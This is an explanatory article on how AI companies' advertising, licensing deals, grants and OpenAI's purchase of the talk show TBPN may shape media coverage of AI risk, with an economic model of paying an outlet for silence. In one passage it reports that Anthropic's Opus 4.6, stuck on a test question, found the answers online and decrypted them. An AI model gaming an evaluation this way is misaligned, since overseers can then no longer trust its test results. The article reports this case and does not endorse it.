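# Effects of AI company sponsorship on media and public discourse about AI risk

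## What counts as sponsorship, and what could it change?

Media sponsorship is payment to an outlet or creator by a party with an interest in what they publish. Companies that develop AI, their investors and political groups linked to them now buy advertising on podcasts and in newsletters, license articles from publishers, fund journalism and hire influencers. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bought a talk show. Researchers have long studied whether advertisers in tobacco, cars, finance and fossil fuels changed what the press published about those industries. The same question applies to AI risk, meaning any harm from AI that media may cover, from job loss and fraud to misuse for weapons.

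The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026), a podcast episode of 1 March, is an ordinary example of sponsorship. The host, Nathan Labenz, opens with an advertisement for Granola, which sells AI software for meeting notes. He describes his own week of working sessions and says Granola can turn the promises he made to teammates into a to-do list. He also mentions that two of the company's investors are past guests of the show. Then he introduces Irving, whose institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Eighteen minutes in, halfway through a discussion of threats from AI, the show breaks for more sponsors, including Claude, the AI model of the developer Anthropic.

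For those ads to have mattered, Labenz would have needed to know who was paying when he booked, recorded or edited the episode. The sponsor would also have needed to care what the episode said, which is more plausible for Anthropic, a developer of the kind of model the institute tests, than for a seller of note-taking software. And the episode would have to differ from the one Labenz would have made with no sponsor, or with a mattress company as the sponsor. That difference wouldn't require an order from anyone, since a host can guess what a sponsor would dislike, but we can't check for it by comparing the two versions because only one was made.

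The published version shows little sign of softening. In his introduction on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz says that Irving paints "a genuinely alarming picture", and that the institute's red team has never failed to break a model's safeguards. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an episode on engineered pandemics, also carried a Claude ad slot. In it, Labenz hopes that listeners are "properly alarmed", and recounts how Anthropic's Opus 4.6, stuck on a test question, found the answers online and worked out how to decrypt them. Anthropic had already published that story, so repeating it probably posed little risk to the host.

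### Forms of payment, by control

*Sponsored Editorial Content in Digital Journalism* (Hardy, 2021), a review of research on paid material in news, bases its definitions on the difference between paying for content and controlling it. If the marketer controls the message, the usual word is advertising. If the publisher takes the money and keeps control, the traditional word is sponsorship, in a narrower sense than the one above. Much of what publishers now sell mixes the two, so Britain's advertising regulator asks both whether a brand paid for a piece and whether the brand had control over it.

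That distinction concerns the paid item itself. A reader who wants to know about AI risk has more reason to care how much the payment influences the rest of the outlet's work. The table is ordered roughly from least influence to most.

| Form | What the payer formally controls | Where the payment meets the outlet's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Display ad | The ad's words and pictures | The ad sits beside an article. Automated systems place many such ads, so the writer may not know who paid |
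| Licensing deal | Its own use of the publisher's articles, in AI products or training | The publisher will want the contract renewed |
| Grant | Which post or subject the money supports | The outlet employs reporters it could not otherwise afford |
| Event sponsorship | Its branding, and sometimes a place on the programme | The payer's staff may share a stage with the outlet's journalists |
| Host-read ad | The main claims about the product | The host vouches for the product in the voice that delivers the show |
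| Sponsored content | All or part of an article or segment | The material looks or sounds like the outlet's own |
| Ownership | Budget, staff and whether the outlet continues | Everything, except where a contract sets limits |

A sponsor's formal control over coverage is an imperfect guide to its leverage. A licensing deal gives an AI company no say over a publisher's articles, but a publisher that relies on the fee may worry more about offending the company than it would about losing one banner ad. This is an inference from incentives, and how strong it is depends on the sums involved, which the next section covers.

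The categories also overlap in practice. In the spring of 2026 The Ringer, a podcast network owned by Spotify, went beyond host-read ads under a sponsorship deal with OpenAI and built ChatGPT into segments of its shows. Its founder, Bill Simmons, later dropped the deal and said of the segments that "our audience just didn't like them", according to Katz (2026), in *Bill Simmons Ends The Ringer’s ChatGPT Partnership After Fan Backlash*. One of the network's hosts had also criticised the experiment. The segments promoted an AI product and had nothing to do with AI risk, but the episode shows that audiences, as well as sponsors, can influence a show.

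### The firewall

Newspapers long ago adopted a rule, known as the firewall, to protect their reporting from advertisers' pressure. American journalists also call it the separation of church and state. Under this rule, the people who sell advertising or raise money have no say over editorial decisions. An advertising manager who loses an account over a story can complain but cannot pull the story. The reporter may never have known the account existed, and earns the same salary whether or not the newspaper loses it. The protection was never complete, because someone at the top still sees both sides of the business.

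The studies that Hardy reviews commonly find that the wall between news and business has become porous, and some writers now prefer the word "curtain". An internal New York Times report of 2014 urged the paper to give up the wall metaphor altogether. A year later Almar Latour, an editor at The Wall Street Journal, proposed the metaphor of canals instead. At small local news start-ups, journalists were doing the business work as well as the reporting.

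A newsletter or podcast that one person runs has no separate staff to handle advertising. The email that Labenz signed for the Irving episode of The Cognitive Revolution opens with the Granola ad and then immediately introduces the guest, both in his own first person. Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, an interview with two Anthropic researchers, carried an ad for Scale AI, a company that sells data and services to AI developers. The show notes also invite readers to sponsor a future episode. Neither example shows a host changing what they say to suit a sponsor. A solo host also has no publisher to pressure them and can turn down a sponsor without asking anyone. But the audience has to rely on the host's character for the independence that a newspaper at least tries to secure through its organisation.

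Some funders promise a firewall. The Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that supports journalists covering AI in established newsrooms, told the news site Semafor that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* was about donors who worry about AI, on the opposite side of the argument from AI companies, but the same question about control applies to them.

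OpenAI made a similar promise when it bought TBPN, a daily live talk show about technology and business. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. It also said that TBPN would be part of the company's strategy organisation, under the executive Chris Lehane, and that the show's team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. The agreement therefore formally protects editorial decisions, but it also gives the people who make them promotional work for OpenAI, which a traditional firewall would keep separate from editorial work.

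OpenAI's purchase of TBPN also changed who else funds the show. The trade site Net Influencer reported that TBPN's sponsors before the sale included Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. Under OpenAI, the show is winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. That frees the hosts from worrying about many advertisers but leaves them dependent on a single company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). He may well mean it, but his prediction can be tested only against the show's later coverage.

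### What could change

The crudest effect of sponsorship would be that a story never runs. Media researchers call it agenda cutting when coverage of a subject or company falls rather than changes in tone. No single reader can see this happen. To detect it, a researcher has to count stories and have some independent reason to expect more of them.

An outlet might instead cover AI risk as much as before but focus on a different risk. On The Cognitive Revolution, Irving divided his institute's work between catastrophic risks and large-scale effects on society. The first group covers biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. The second includes AI that persuades people, emotional dependence on AI, and the resilience of critical infrastructure to attack. He also mentioned gradual disempowerment,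 the possibility that people lose their influence over society bit by bit without any single disaster. News outlets already report on other harms, such as discrimination, lost jobs, fraud, harm to children, the use of copyrighted work without permission, and the energy and water that data centres consume.

People who study AI coverage disagree about which of these get too much attention. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued that stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms, a view that appears in Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The journalist Karen Hao said on Reveal's *The Race to Stop AI's Threats to Democracy* (2025) that many in Silicon Valley warn of threats out of science fiction while the real risks are already here. Others, including Labenz, think the catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The dispute matters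 for measuring a sponsor's effect because the total number of "AI risk stories" could stay the same while coverage shifted from one harm to another.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, and it affects which causes and remedies seem natural. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. One article might focus on parental supervision, another on the company releasing the product too early, and a third on a gap in the law. All three could be factually accurate and still leave readers with different ideas about who should act.

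The choice of guests and sources also shapes coverage. A 2018 study of British news at the Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements. Nielsen reports that a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures don't involve payment. Companies hold launches and have press officers, and reporters on deadline use the material they have at hand. So when a sponsored outlet quotes mostly industry people, a researcher has to ask whether it does so more than outlets without sponsors.

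Unasked questions are the hardest part to study. A host might never ask an evaluator which developer's safeguards were easiest to break. But details can be missing from a conversation for many reasons. When Labenz asked Irving to estimate the probability of disaster, Irving declined because he is a civil servant, and he would not say exactly what access developers give his institute. A listener who noticed only that these details were missing and that Claude was a sponsor could easily have wrongly blamed the sponsorship.

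### Influence and selection

Imagine ten technology podcasts, five of which carry ads from an AI developer. On the five with ads, two episodes in ten discuss AI risk, compared with four in ten on the others. This gap could be due to influence, if all ten shows started at four and the five with ads dropped to two after the money arrived. It could also be due to selection, if those five shows were always at two because they mostly interview founders about products, and the developer bought ads there because people who listen to founders also buy software. Both explanations produce the same gap, but only the first involves a change in what hosts say.

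Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, has made this argument about TBPN. According to KQ2, a Missouri television station, he called OpenAI's promise of editorial independence irrelevant because a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI was never "in the show's DNA". If he is right, gentle coverage of OpenAI after the sale would be poor evidence that the purchase softened TBPN's coverage, though OpenAI would still have put money into a gentle show.

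Occasionally the order of events rules out influence. In February 2026 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs its own podcast, published an interview with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. Labenz later ran the same conversation on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, as *It's Crunch Time*, and the ads included one for Claude. That ad cannot have shaped what Cotra said or what her interviewer asked, because another show had already recorded the interview. At most, it could have affected Labenz's decision to run the episode.

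Selection can also bias the comparison the other way. The Cognitive Revolution had Google's Gemini as a sponsor in September 2025 and Claude in 2026, so at least two leading developers have paid to reach an audience that hears a lot about AI risk. If developers favour such shows, sponsored podcasts will discuss risk more than average. The comparison could then hide a real softening effect, because a show that had gone from six episodes in ten on risk to five could still cover it more often than unsponsored shows.

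The same difficulty applies when an outlet's financial interests are opposed to those of AI companies. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which produces Reveal, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft when the show broadcast its interview with Hao, and the show's notes disclosed the lawsuit. A lawsuit like this might lead an outlet to criticise OpenAI, or the outlet might have sued because it already tended to criticise large companies.

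To separate influence from selection, researchers need coverage from before and after the money arrived, or an advertiser that came or went for reasons unrelated to the coverage. Controlled studies of other industries have done this by comparing outlets over time while holding other differences as constant as they could. The evidence on AI consists mostly of cases, such as the sale of TBPN, and of patterns in who advertises where. A case can establish that a payment took place and what the contract promised, but rarely what a host would have said without the money. Claims that AI sponsors change coverage therefore rely heavily on evidence from older industries, and they are only as good as the resemblance between, say, a cigarette company buying magazine pages and an AI developer buying three minutes of a podcast.

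## How does AI company money reach the media?

AI companies pay the media mainly by buying advertising, licensing articles, giving grants and, in OpenAI's case, buying an outlet. Advertising is the most familiar of these and the hardest to total, because most published spending figures come from firms that count the ads they can find and estimate what each one cost.

### Advertising

The tracking firm iSpot estimated for Marketing Brew (2026) how much five companies spent on advertising on American linear television (scheduled channels rather than streaming). Google's figures cover ads for its AI products.

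| Company | All of 2025 | 1 January to 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |

Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that AI companies' advertising was a "full-on ad blitz to build trust" among consumers with mixed feelings about AI. If she is right, the companies are advertising to improve their reputation as well as to win customers. An advertiser that wants trust has more reason to object to its ad running alongside a frightening programme than one that only wants sign-ups.

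Other trackers get very different totals. Marty Swant, a freelance writer, cited an estimate by the firm MediaRadar that fewer than a dozen leading AI companies spent over $300 million on all advertising between October 2024 and October 2025. MediaRadar put OpenAI's spending on ChatGPT ads at $30 million, less than half of iSpot's estimate for OpenAI's television ads alone in 2025. A burst of ads in the last weeks of the year might explain some of that gap. The gap for Google is harder to explain that way. MediaRadar found nearly $17 million of Gemini advertising, but iSpot may also have counted phones and other products with AI features. A third firm, Sensor Tower, estimated that AI brands spent more than $200 million on American digital ads in a single quarter, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Q2 2025 sees 121% surge in US digital ad spend*. The totals are uncertain, but iSpot and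 Sensor Tower both found steep growth.

Podcasts get much less. In Podscribe's *August 2026 Top Podcast Advertisers* (2026), ChatGPT ranks seventh, with an estimated $3.0 million for the month. Podscribe puts the rise since July at 6,095%, which implies that OpenAI spent about $48,000 that month. The top advertiser, the phone company Mint Mobile, spent $4.9 million. Meta had already spent $5.2 million on podcast ads in March 2026 and placed most of them on news shows, according to Magellan AI figures in Barrett Media's *Top 15 Podcast Advertisers Spent Nearly $65 Million in March* (2026). The ranking doesn't separate Meta's AI ads from its other ads, though an editor worried about losing Meta's business may not care much which products the ads are for.

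Podcasts are small businesses, so these sums can be a large share of their income, even though they are small compared with a television budget. TBPN, the talk show that OpenAI later bought, earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025. OpenAI's podcast spending in August 2026 equaled seven months of that revenue.

Neither ranking shows how much of the money went to programmes that discuss AI. The ads themselves are the best record for those programmes. Claude and Gemini have sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, Scale AI has sponsored Dwarkesh Podcast, and ChatGPT sponsored The Ringer. According to Shira's Newsletter, TBPN's sponsors before the sale included Gemini and two financial technology companies, Ramp and Plaid, and the show had a partnership with the New York Stock Exchange. So developers sponsor shows that interview their own executives and researchers, alongside companies with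 no obvious stake in what anyone says about AI risk.

Shira's Newsletter also calculated that if TBPN had earned the $30 million that some expected for 2026, it would have taken in about $2.5 million a month from roughly 70,000 viewers an episode. Sponsors pay that much because the viewers are founders, investors and executives. A specialist show can therefore do well with a few large sponsors, but losing one would noticeably reduce its revenue.

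An outlet can give up this kind of money, as The Ringer eventually did. TBPN is also giving up its advertisers, but it is replacing them with an owner.

### Licensing deals

A licensing deal may let an AI company train models on a publisher's articles, use them in a chatbot that looks up articles and answers users' questions with a summary and a link, or both. The Guardian's deal with OpenAI covers short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT. The New York Times's deal with Amazon also allows training, whereas the French newspaper Le Monde excluded it from its deal with the AI search company Perplexity. Besides money, publishers often get access to the AI company's software.

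Press Gazette, a British trade title that tracks these agreements, listed 41 of them and 23 lawsuits against AI companies at the end of May 2026. The agreements involve far more than 41 publishers, since one entry, for the start-up Prorata.ai, covers over 500 publications. OpenAI is a party to 17 of the deals. Anthropic appears in the tracker only as the defendant in a lawsuit by the social media company Reddit.

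Most publishers keep the price of their deals with AI companies secret. The deals below are some of those for which Press Gazette gives a price or some indication of it.

| Publisher | Payer | Payment | What the payer may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Reportedly over $250 million in five years | The publisher's articles, under a deal from 2024 |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archives and new articles from US and UK titles |
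| The New York Times | Amazon | Reportedly $20–25 million a year | Summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa, and training |
| Reach, owner of the Mirror and Express | Amazon | Varies with use | Articles for the Nova model and for Alexa's answers |
| Future, a magazine publisher | OpenAI | "Not financially material" | Articles for OpenAI's users |

News Corp's deals are unusually large. If OpenAI pays in equal instalments and Meta pays the maximum, News Corp now collects about $100 million a year from the two companies. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year.

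Amazon's fee is only about 1% of The New York Times' 2024 revenue, but that figure probably understates how much an executive would miss it. The newspaper has already paid for the reporting, so selling it again costs little and most of the fee can become profit. Still, a publisher of that size could keep operating without the fee.

Some publishers also take money from some AI companies while suing others. The New York Times takes a fee from Amazon and is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The Guardian has deals with OpenAI and Google, and has joined other publishers in a suit against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. News Corp, whose contract with OpenAI is the largest of its kind, is suing Perplexity. Its Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI had missed targets for users and revenue. One such story is little evidence about the rest of the coverage, but it shows that signing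 a contract with an AI company doesn't always stop a publisher from printing bad news about that company.

Google's recent payments are harder to classify. In December 2025 it began a pilot programme with publishers including The Guardian, The Washington Post, Der Spiegel and The Times of India, and the Financial Times joined in February. The publishers try out AI-written article overviews and audio briefings on Google News, and Google is believed to pay them cash, though it doesn't call the payments licences. Press Gazette notes that people have compared the scheme to Google News Showcase, which has distributed at least $1 billion to publishers since 2020. Many in the industry regard Showcase as a way to buy goodwill. If the same is true of the pilot, Google is paying for a good relationship with publishers as much as for their articles, and a publisher could lose the money if the relationship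 soured.

Publishers have little bargaining power in most of these negotiations. OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of*. A country's second-largest publisher may therefore have nobody to sell to. Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces instead. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the first publishers in Microsoft's are the Associated Press, USA Today's owner and the magazine group People Inc., and that Perplexity has set aside $42.5 million to share among publishers according to how often its users and software draw on their work.

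In a memo to staff, Reach's chief executive, Piers North, welcomed payment by use because it would show Reach how Amazon uses its articles. He didn't mention that, unlike a flat fee, payment by use can fall when the AI company changes its product, even if nobody cancels a contract. The publisher may never learn whether the change had anything to do with its coverage.

### Grants

Most of OpenAI's journalism grants pay newsrooms to use AI, not to report on it. The largest recipient is the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that funds local news organisations. In 2023 OpenAI gave it $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's technology. OpenAI has since promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The first round paid for a studio that helps newsrooms build AI tools and for direct grants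 to 31 organisations, which used the tools for tasks including fundraising, data analysis and translation. The second round will also give more newsrooms access to the business version of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's Tom Rubin told Axios that the company regards these partnerships as part of its mission, not as a commercial necessity. They still benefit OpenAI commercially, even without any influence over articles. A newsroom that relies on ChatGPT for fundraising and translation may keep paying for it after the credits run out, and OpenAI gains goodwill in an industry that is suing it.

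If the American Journalism Project split all of the new money among 31 newsrooms, each would get about $80,000 a year. That is a negligible sum for OpenAI, but it could pay someone's salary at a small nonprofit newsroom.

The other large programme does pay for jobs. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft committed $10 million to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which supports American local news. According to Press Gazette, the first round gave five newsrooms, including Chicago Public Media, Newsday and The Minnesota Star Tribune, a grant to hire one fellow each for two years. The fellows work on AI projects, so they are closer to product developers than to reporters. A rule separating them from the newsroom's AI coverage would be easy to write, but it might be harder to maintain in a small office where the fellow understands AI best.

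OpenAI's three-year agreement with Axios, announced in January 2025, combines a licence with something like a grant. ChatGPT can use Axios articles, with links, and Axios staff get OpenAI's software. OpenAI's money also supports reporting directly. It helped Axios open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, which brought its total to 34 cities.

Axios also covers OpenAI closely. At the end of its exclusive on the American Journalism Project, it discloses its own agreement with OpenAI and says it has editorial independence. The article mentions the copyright suits against OpenAI but quotes only two people, an OpenAI executive and the head of the nonprofit that received the money. Such sourcing is common in short business stories, including those about companies that don't pay the outlet, so it is weak evidence of influence. Groups that warn about AI also give newsrooms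 grants, and those do fund reporting on AI.

### OpenAI buys TBPN

John Coogan and Jordi Hays, two former start-up founders, began the Technology Brothers Podcast in October 2024. In *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (Frankel, 2026), the show's president, Dylan Abruscato, recalls that they first recorded it weekly in a dark room at a Los Angeles club. In March 2025 they renamed it TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, and were soon broadcasting live for three hours every weekday. The show is styled after sports television. The hosts interview executives, trade industry gossip and bang a giant gong when a company raises money.

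TBPN has never tried to reach the general public. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Bought a Livestream No One Watches*, Coogan put its core audience at about 200,000 founders, executives and other important people in technology and finance. The hosts insist that they aren't journalists, according to Malay Mail (2026).

The business was profitable in 2025 without outside investors, and it ran a regional Super Bowl ad early in 2026, Tubefilter (2026) reported. Two accounts of its prospects for 2026 differ, though both cite The Wall Street Journal. Axios reported a plan to triple advertising income to $15 million, while Net Influencer reported that the show was on track to pass $30 million.

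On 2 April 2026 Coogan announced on air that OpenAI had bought the show. Altman had invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent, about 13 years earlier, and had been a guest on the show several times, most recently in February.

Neither OpenAI nor TBPN disclosed the sale price. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) says the Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions", while Frankel gives a reported $100–125 million. Even $100 million is 20 times what TBPN earned from advertising in 2025, and OpenAI chose to wind that advertising down, so it was probably not looking for a return from the show itself. OpenAI could easily afford the purchase, having just raised $122 billion.

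OpenAI's own statement fairly clearly presents the purchase as a way to change how the company communicates with the public. Fidji Simo, the executive who led the purchase, wrote that the usual approach to corporate communications doesn't suit OpenAI, and that the company has a responsibility to create room for "a real, constructive conversation" about the changes AI brings. She had recently told staff to stop chasing "side quests", and OpenAI had closed its video app Sora. According to The Information, she made an exception for this purchase after a series of public relations mistakes.

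OpenAI hasn't disclosed the terms behind its promise of editorial independence, so outsiders can't tell what the hosts could do if the company broke its word. Coogan told viewers, "We can say whatever we want because we're live", and added that the hosts don't need to clear anything with anyone. Nobody can approve three hours of unscripted talk in advance, but the hosts could still censor themselves or choose guests cautiously.

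TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose team belongs to the strategy organisation under Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved its work with governments into the same organisation the day after the purchase. So TBPN's closest colleagues manage OpenAI's relations with politicians rather than sell ChatGPT. Simo went on leave that same day, and the chief marketing officer stepped down.

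The hosts' promotional work may compromise them more than the ownership does, since someone who helps plan how a company presents a product can't easily question the company about it. Hays openly described the change in the announcement as "Moving from commentary to real impact" on how people receive and understand the technology.

#### Critics and defenders

Other critics share Martin Peers's view that the show was already gentle. Elizabeth Spiers, a co-founder of the website Gawker, said in Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) that the hosts generally believe most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society. Futrelle called their interviews puffballs and quoted Patrick Redford of Defector, who thought the show was already "indistinguishable from marketing".

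The Decoder, a news site about AI, asked why OpenAI would buy TBPN if it didn't want to influence coverage, since it could have reached the same viewers as a sponsor. It concluded that OpenAI cares less about how the show treats OpenAI than about how people see AI in general. This is the criticism that bears most directly on AI risk. A show could question OpenAI sharply about a bad product launch and keep its promise of independence, but still leave its audience with the impression that AI's dangers are a niche concern.

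TBPN's small audience suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to sway the public. In March 2026 an NBC News poll found that most American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 70,000 viewers in the technology business won't change that. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology and politics at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public that OpenAI was trying to control the conversation inside the industry. The people in that conversation build and fund AI, and some of them advise politicians, so it could matter for AI risk even if ordinary voters never watch the show. O'Mara also saw a danger for OpenAI, which is that viewers may take TBPN less seriously if they come to see it as a company mouthpiece.

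The deal also had defenders. Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2026), argued in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions* that it wasn't "totally crazy". Jonathan Hunt (2026) defended it more fully in *OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*. Hunt runs media at HubSpot, a software company that has bought several outlets, including the business newsletter The Hustle. He thinks audiences don't care who owns an outlet as long as people they trust keep producing something worth their time, and that an owner that damages this trust destroys what it paid for.

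That gives OpenAI a reason to leave the hosts alone. But Hunt's experience comes from an easier case, because a newsletter about business ideas seldom has to cover HubSpot, whereas a daily technology show has to cover OpenAI all the time. His argument also concerns whether the audience stays, and viewers may well stay with a show that says less about AI risk than it used to, particularly if they never watched it for that. Hunt accepts that the conflict of interest is a valid concern. He also presents it as a strength of the deal that OpenAI is now closer to where people form their opinions, though critics would call that the problem.

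#### After the sale

Two months later, TBPN was still on air for three hours a day and had about 70,000 regular viewers, according to Frankel. On 19 May, Tyler Cosgrove, a co-host who leads the show's engineering, also appeared in a livestream on OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, about how TBPN works behind the scenes. This was a small example of the work outside the show that Simo had described.

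When OpenAI bought TBPN, Axios doubted that OpenAI's competitors would keep sending their executives to the show. If they stay away, TBPN could end up interviewing mainly OpenAI's partners and investors, and the range of opinion on the show will narrow even if OpenAI never interferes. TBPN is also vulnerable because it gets most of its audience on X, which Elon Musk owns. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time of the sale, and Futrelle pointed out that he could reduce the show's reach on X.

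### Media run by investors

OpenAI was following the example of Silicon Valley investors. The best known is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, including AI companies. Futrelle writes that the firm courted reporters with great success after its founding in 2009. It soured on them when they began asking critical questions about the firm and Zenefits, a company it had backed. It then hired journalists to produce its own podcasts and articles.

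In 2021 the firm launched Future, an online magazine with an optimistic view of technology, and closed it about 18 months later. The newsletter Memorandum attributes the closure to collapsing traffic and departing staff. In April 2025 the firm bought an existing podcast network, Turpentine, and made its founder, Erik Torenberg, a general partner. The change makes sense, since it's easier to buy an audience that already trusts its hosts than to build one for consistently optimistic articles. OpenAI also bought an existing media outlet a year later.

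An investor's interest in AI coverage is broader than a developer's. Andreessen Horowitz gains if AI start-ups do well, so it has reason to prefer favourable coverage of the whole field, including competing companies. A partner who also runs podcasts shares that interest personally. This partner is tied to the podcasts more closely than any advertiser is, but listeners who hear no ad may not think about the connection.

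Companies used media to improve their reputations long before AI. In the 1950s, General Electric sponsored a television drama series presented by Ronald Reagan. Plaid, a former TBPN sponsor, bought the newsletter This Week in Fintech shortly before OpenAI bought TBPN. These examples make OpenAI's purchase seem less unusual, but OpenAI has more to gain than General Electric did from shaping a debate about whether its main product is safe.

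### What an outlet stands to lose

A payment gives the payer more leverage when it provides a larger share of the outlet's income and when the payer can easily stop it. Advertisers can stop most easily. OpenAI raised its podcast spending from about $48,000 to $3.0 million in a month, and it could presumably cut it just as fast. But an outlet with many sponsors can sell the slot to someone else, as TBPN probably could have done if Google had withdrawn its Gemini ads. Shows with few sponsors, most of them from the AI industry, are most at risk.

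A licensing contract runs for years, so the AI company can't easily end it after one critical article. If licensing affects coverage, the effect should be strongest as renewal approaches. Axios's three-year contract ends around January 2028, and News Corp's five-year contract with OpenAI ends in 2029. Researchers could compare coverage in the months before those dates with coverage earlier in each contract, without relying on leaked emails. The known fees are currently a small share of revenue at The New York Times and Future, but both are large companies, and a smaller publisher could depend much more on such a fee.

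Grants are smaller and end on a fixed date. A newsroom that has hired someone with Lenfest money must find other funding after two years, persuade the funder to renew the grant, or let the person go. That gives a small newsroom a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even though the amount would be trivial to a national newspaper.

OpenAI owns TBPN and can close it, as Andreessen Horowitz closed Future. An owner can also sell an outlet back to its founder, as the gambling company Penn Entertainment did when it sold the media company Barstool Sports back to Dave Portnoy. TBPN's founders, Coogan and Hays, might be able to buy it back too, but they would have to rebuild their advertising business first, and that will get harder the longer they go without it.

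## How can a sponsor change what is published?

An outlet that drops a damaging story to please a sponsor becomes less valuable to readers who wanted that story. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2017), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, built an economic model of this trade-off for a newspaper and a carmaker that may have to recall unsafe cars. They tested it on American newspapers and found that the papers published less about the recalls of carmakers that advertised with them. The model gives the minimum a sponsor would have to pay for an outlet to drop a story, and it can be applied to an AI newsletter or podcast.

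### The price of silence

In the model, the carmaker first offers the newspaper advertising money in return for silence about any recall. The newspaper accepts or refuses. Readers know its choice when they decide whether to subscribe, and chance then determines whether there is a recall. So readers are paying for a newspaper that would warn them of a recall, whether or not one happens.

Suppose the chance of a recall is p and the news is worth v to a reader. A promise to report it is then worth pv to that reader. The promise wins over people who were just short of subscribing, and there are ξpv of them, where ξ measures how many readers are near the point of joining or leaving. Each one earns the newspaper ρ − m, the subscription price minus the cost of serving one more reader. The newspaper therefore gains by staying silent once the sponsor pays more than

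a = (ρ − m)ξpv.

Here is an example with invented figures. An AI newsletter earns $50 a year per subscriber after costs. There is a one-in-ten chance that a certain AI developer will have a serious safety failure this year, and news of it would be worth $10 to a reader. A promise to report it is worth $1 to each reader, and 1,000 people are within $1 of subscribing. The promise brings in 1,000 subscribers, so the developer has to pay at least $50,000 for silence. A free podcast that earns $5 a year per listener, and would also gain 1,000 people, has a threshold of only $5,000. (Strictly, the formula gives the podcast a threshold of zero, because ρ is what the audience pays. The $5 is what other advertisers pay to reach each listener.)

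The sponsor gains from the deal in two ways: it avoids the harm from the story, and it gets the ordinary sales that its ads bring. It will pay if the two together exceed a, or

pσ<sub>c</sub>d + σ<sub>n</sub>e > a,

where σ<sub>c</sub> is the audience of an outlet that would run the story, σ<sub>n</sub> the audience of one that wouldn't, d the harm to the sponsor per reader of the story, and e the profit per reader from the ad. Say the newsletter has 20,000 subscribers if it would run the story and 19,000 if not, the story would cost the developer $20 per reader, and the ad earns it $1 per reader. The expected harm is $40,000 and the ad is worth $19,000. The developer would pay the newsletter's $50,000, though it wouldn't pay that much just to avoid the harm. At a podcast with the same audience, the ad alone is worth more than the $5,000 threshold. The developer could get silence there for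 no more than it would happily pay for an ordinary sponsorship.

Beattie and colleagues extend the model in several ways. The table applies four of these extensions, one at a time, to the same invented outlets.

| Change to the example | Minimum payment to the newsletter | Minimum payment to the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| The outlet could sell the ad slot to someone else for $20,000 | $70,000 | $25,000 |
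| Sponsor and outlet barely trust each other, which wastes half of any payment | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| A second, identical outlet competes for the same audience | $525,000 to each | $52,500 to each |
| The sponsor knows beforehand whether bad news is coming | $500,000 | $50,000 |

If the outlet can sell the slot elsewhere, the sponsor has to beat that offer as well. Beattie and colleagues had in mind newspapers that relied more on carmakers after losing classified ads to free websites such as Craigslist. In the table, other buyers account for $20,000 of the podcast's $25,000 threshold. A small free show's independence may therefore depend much more on its other sponsors than on its listeners. If most of those sponsors are also AI companies, a bad year for the industry would lower the price of all the show's slots at once.

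An outlet's promise to keep quiet in exchange for sponsorship depends on trust, because no court would enforce it. Beattie and colleagues expected personal ties to make such deals easier, for example between a car dealer and the small local newspaper where he advertises. The same might be true for a podcaster who knows an AI developer's staff socially.

A sponsor must pay much more for silence when a second outlet competes for the same readers. If both newsletters stay silent, they share 19,000 readers, but if only one breaks the silence, it gets all 20,000. The sponsor has to compensate each for giving up that chance. This assumes readers see the two newsletters as interchangeable. Podcast listeners often follow a particular host, so competition probably protects AI shows less than the table suggests.

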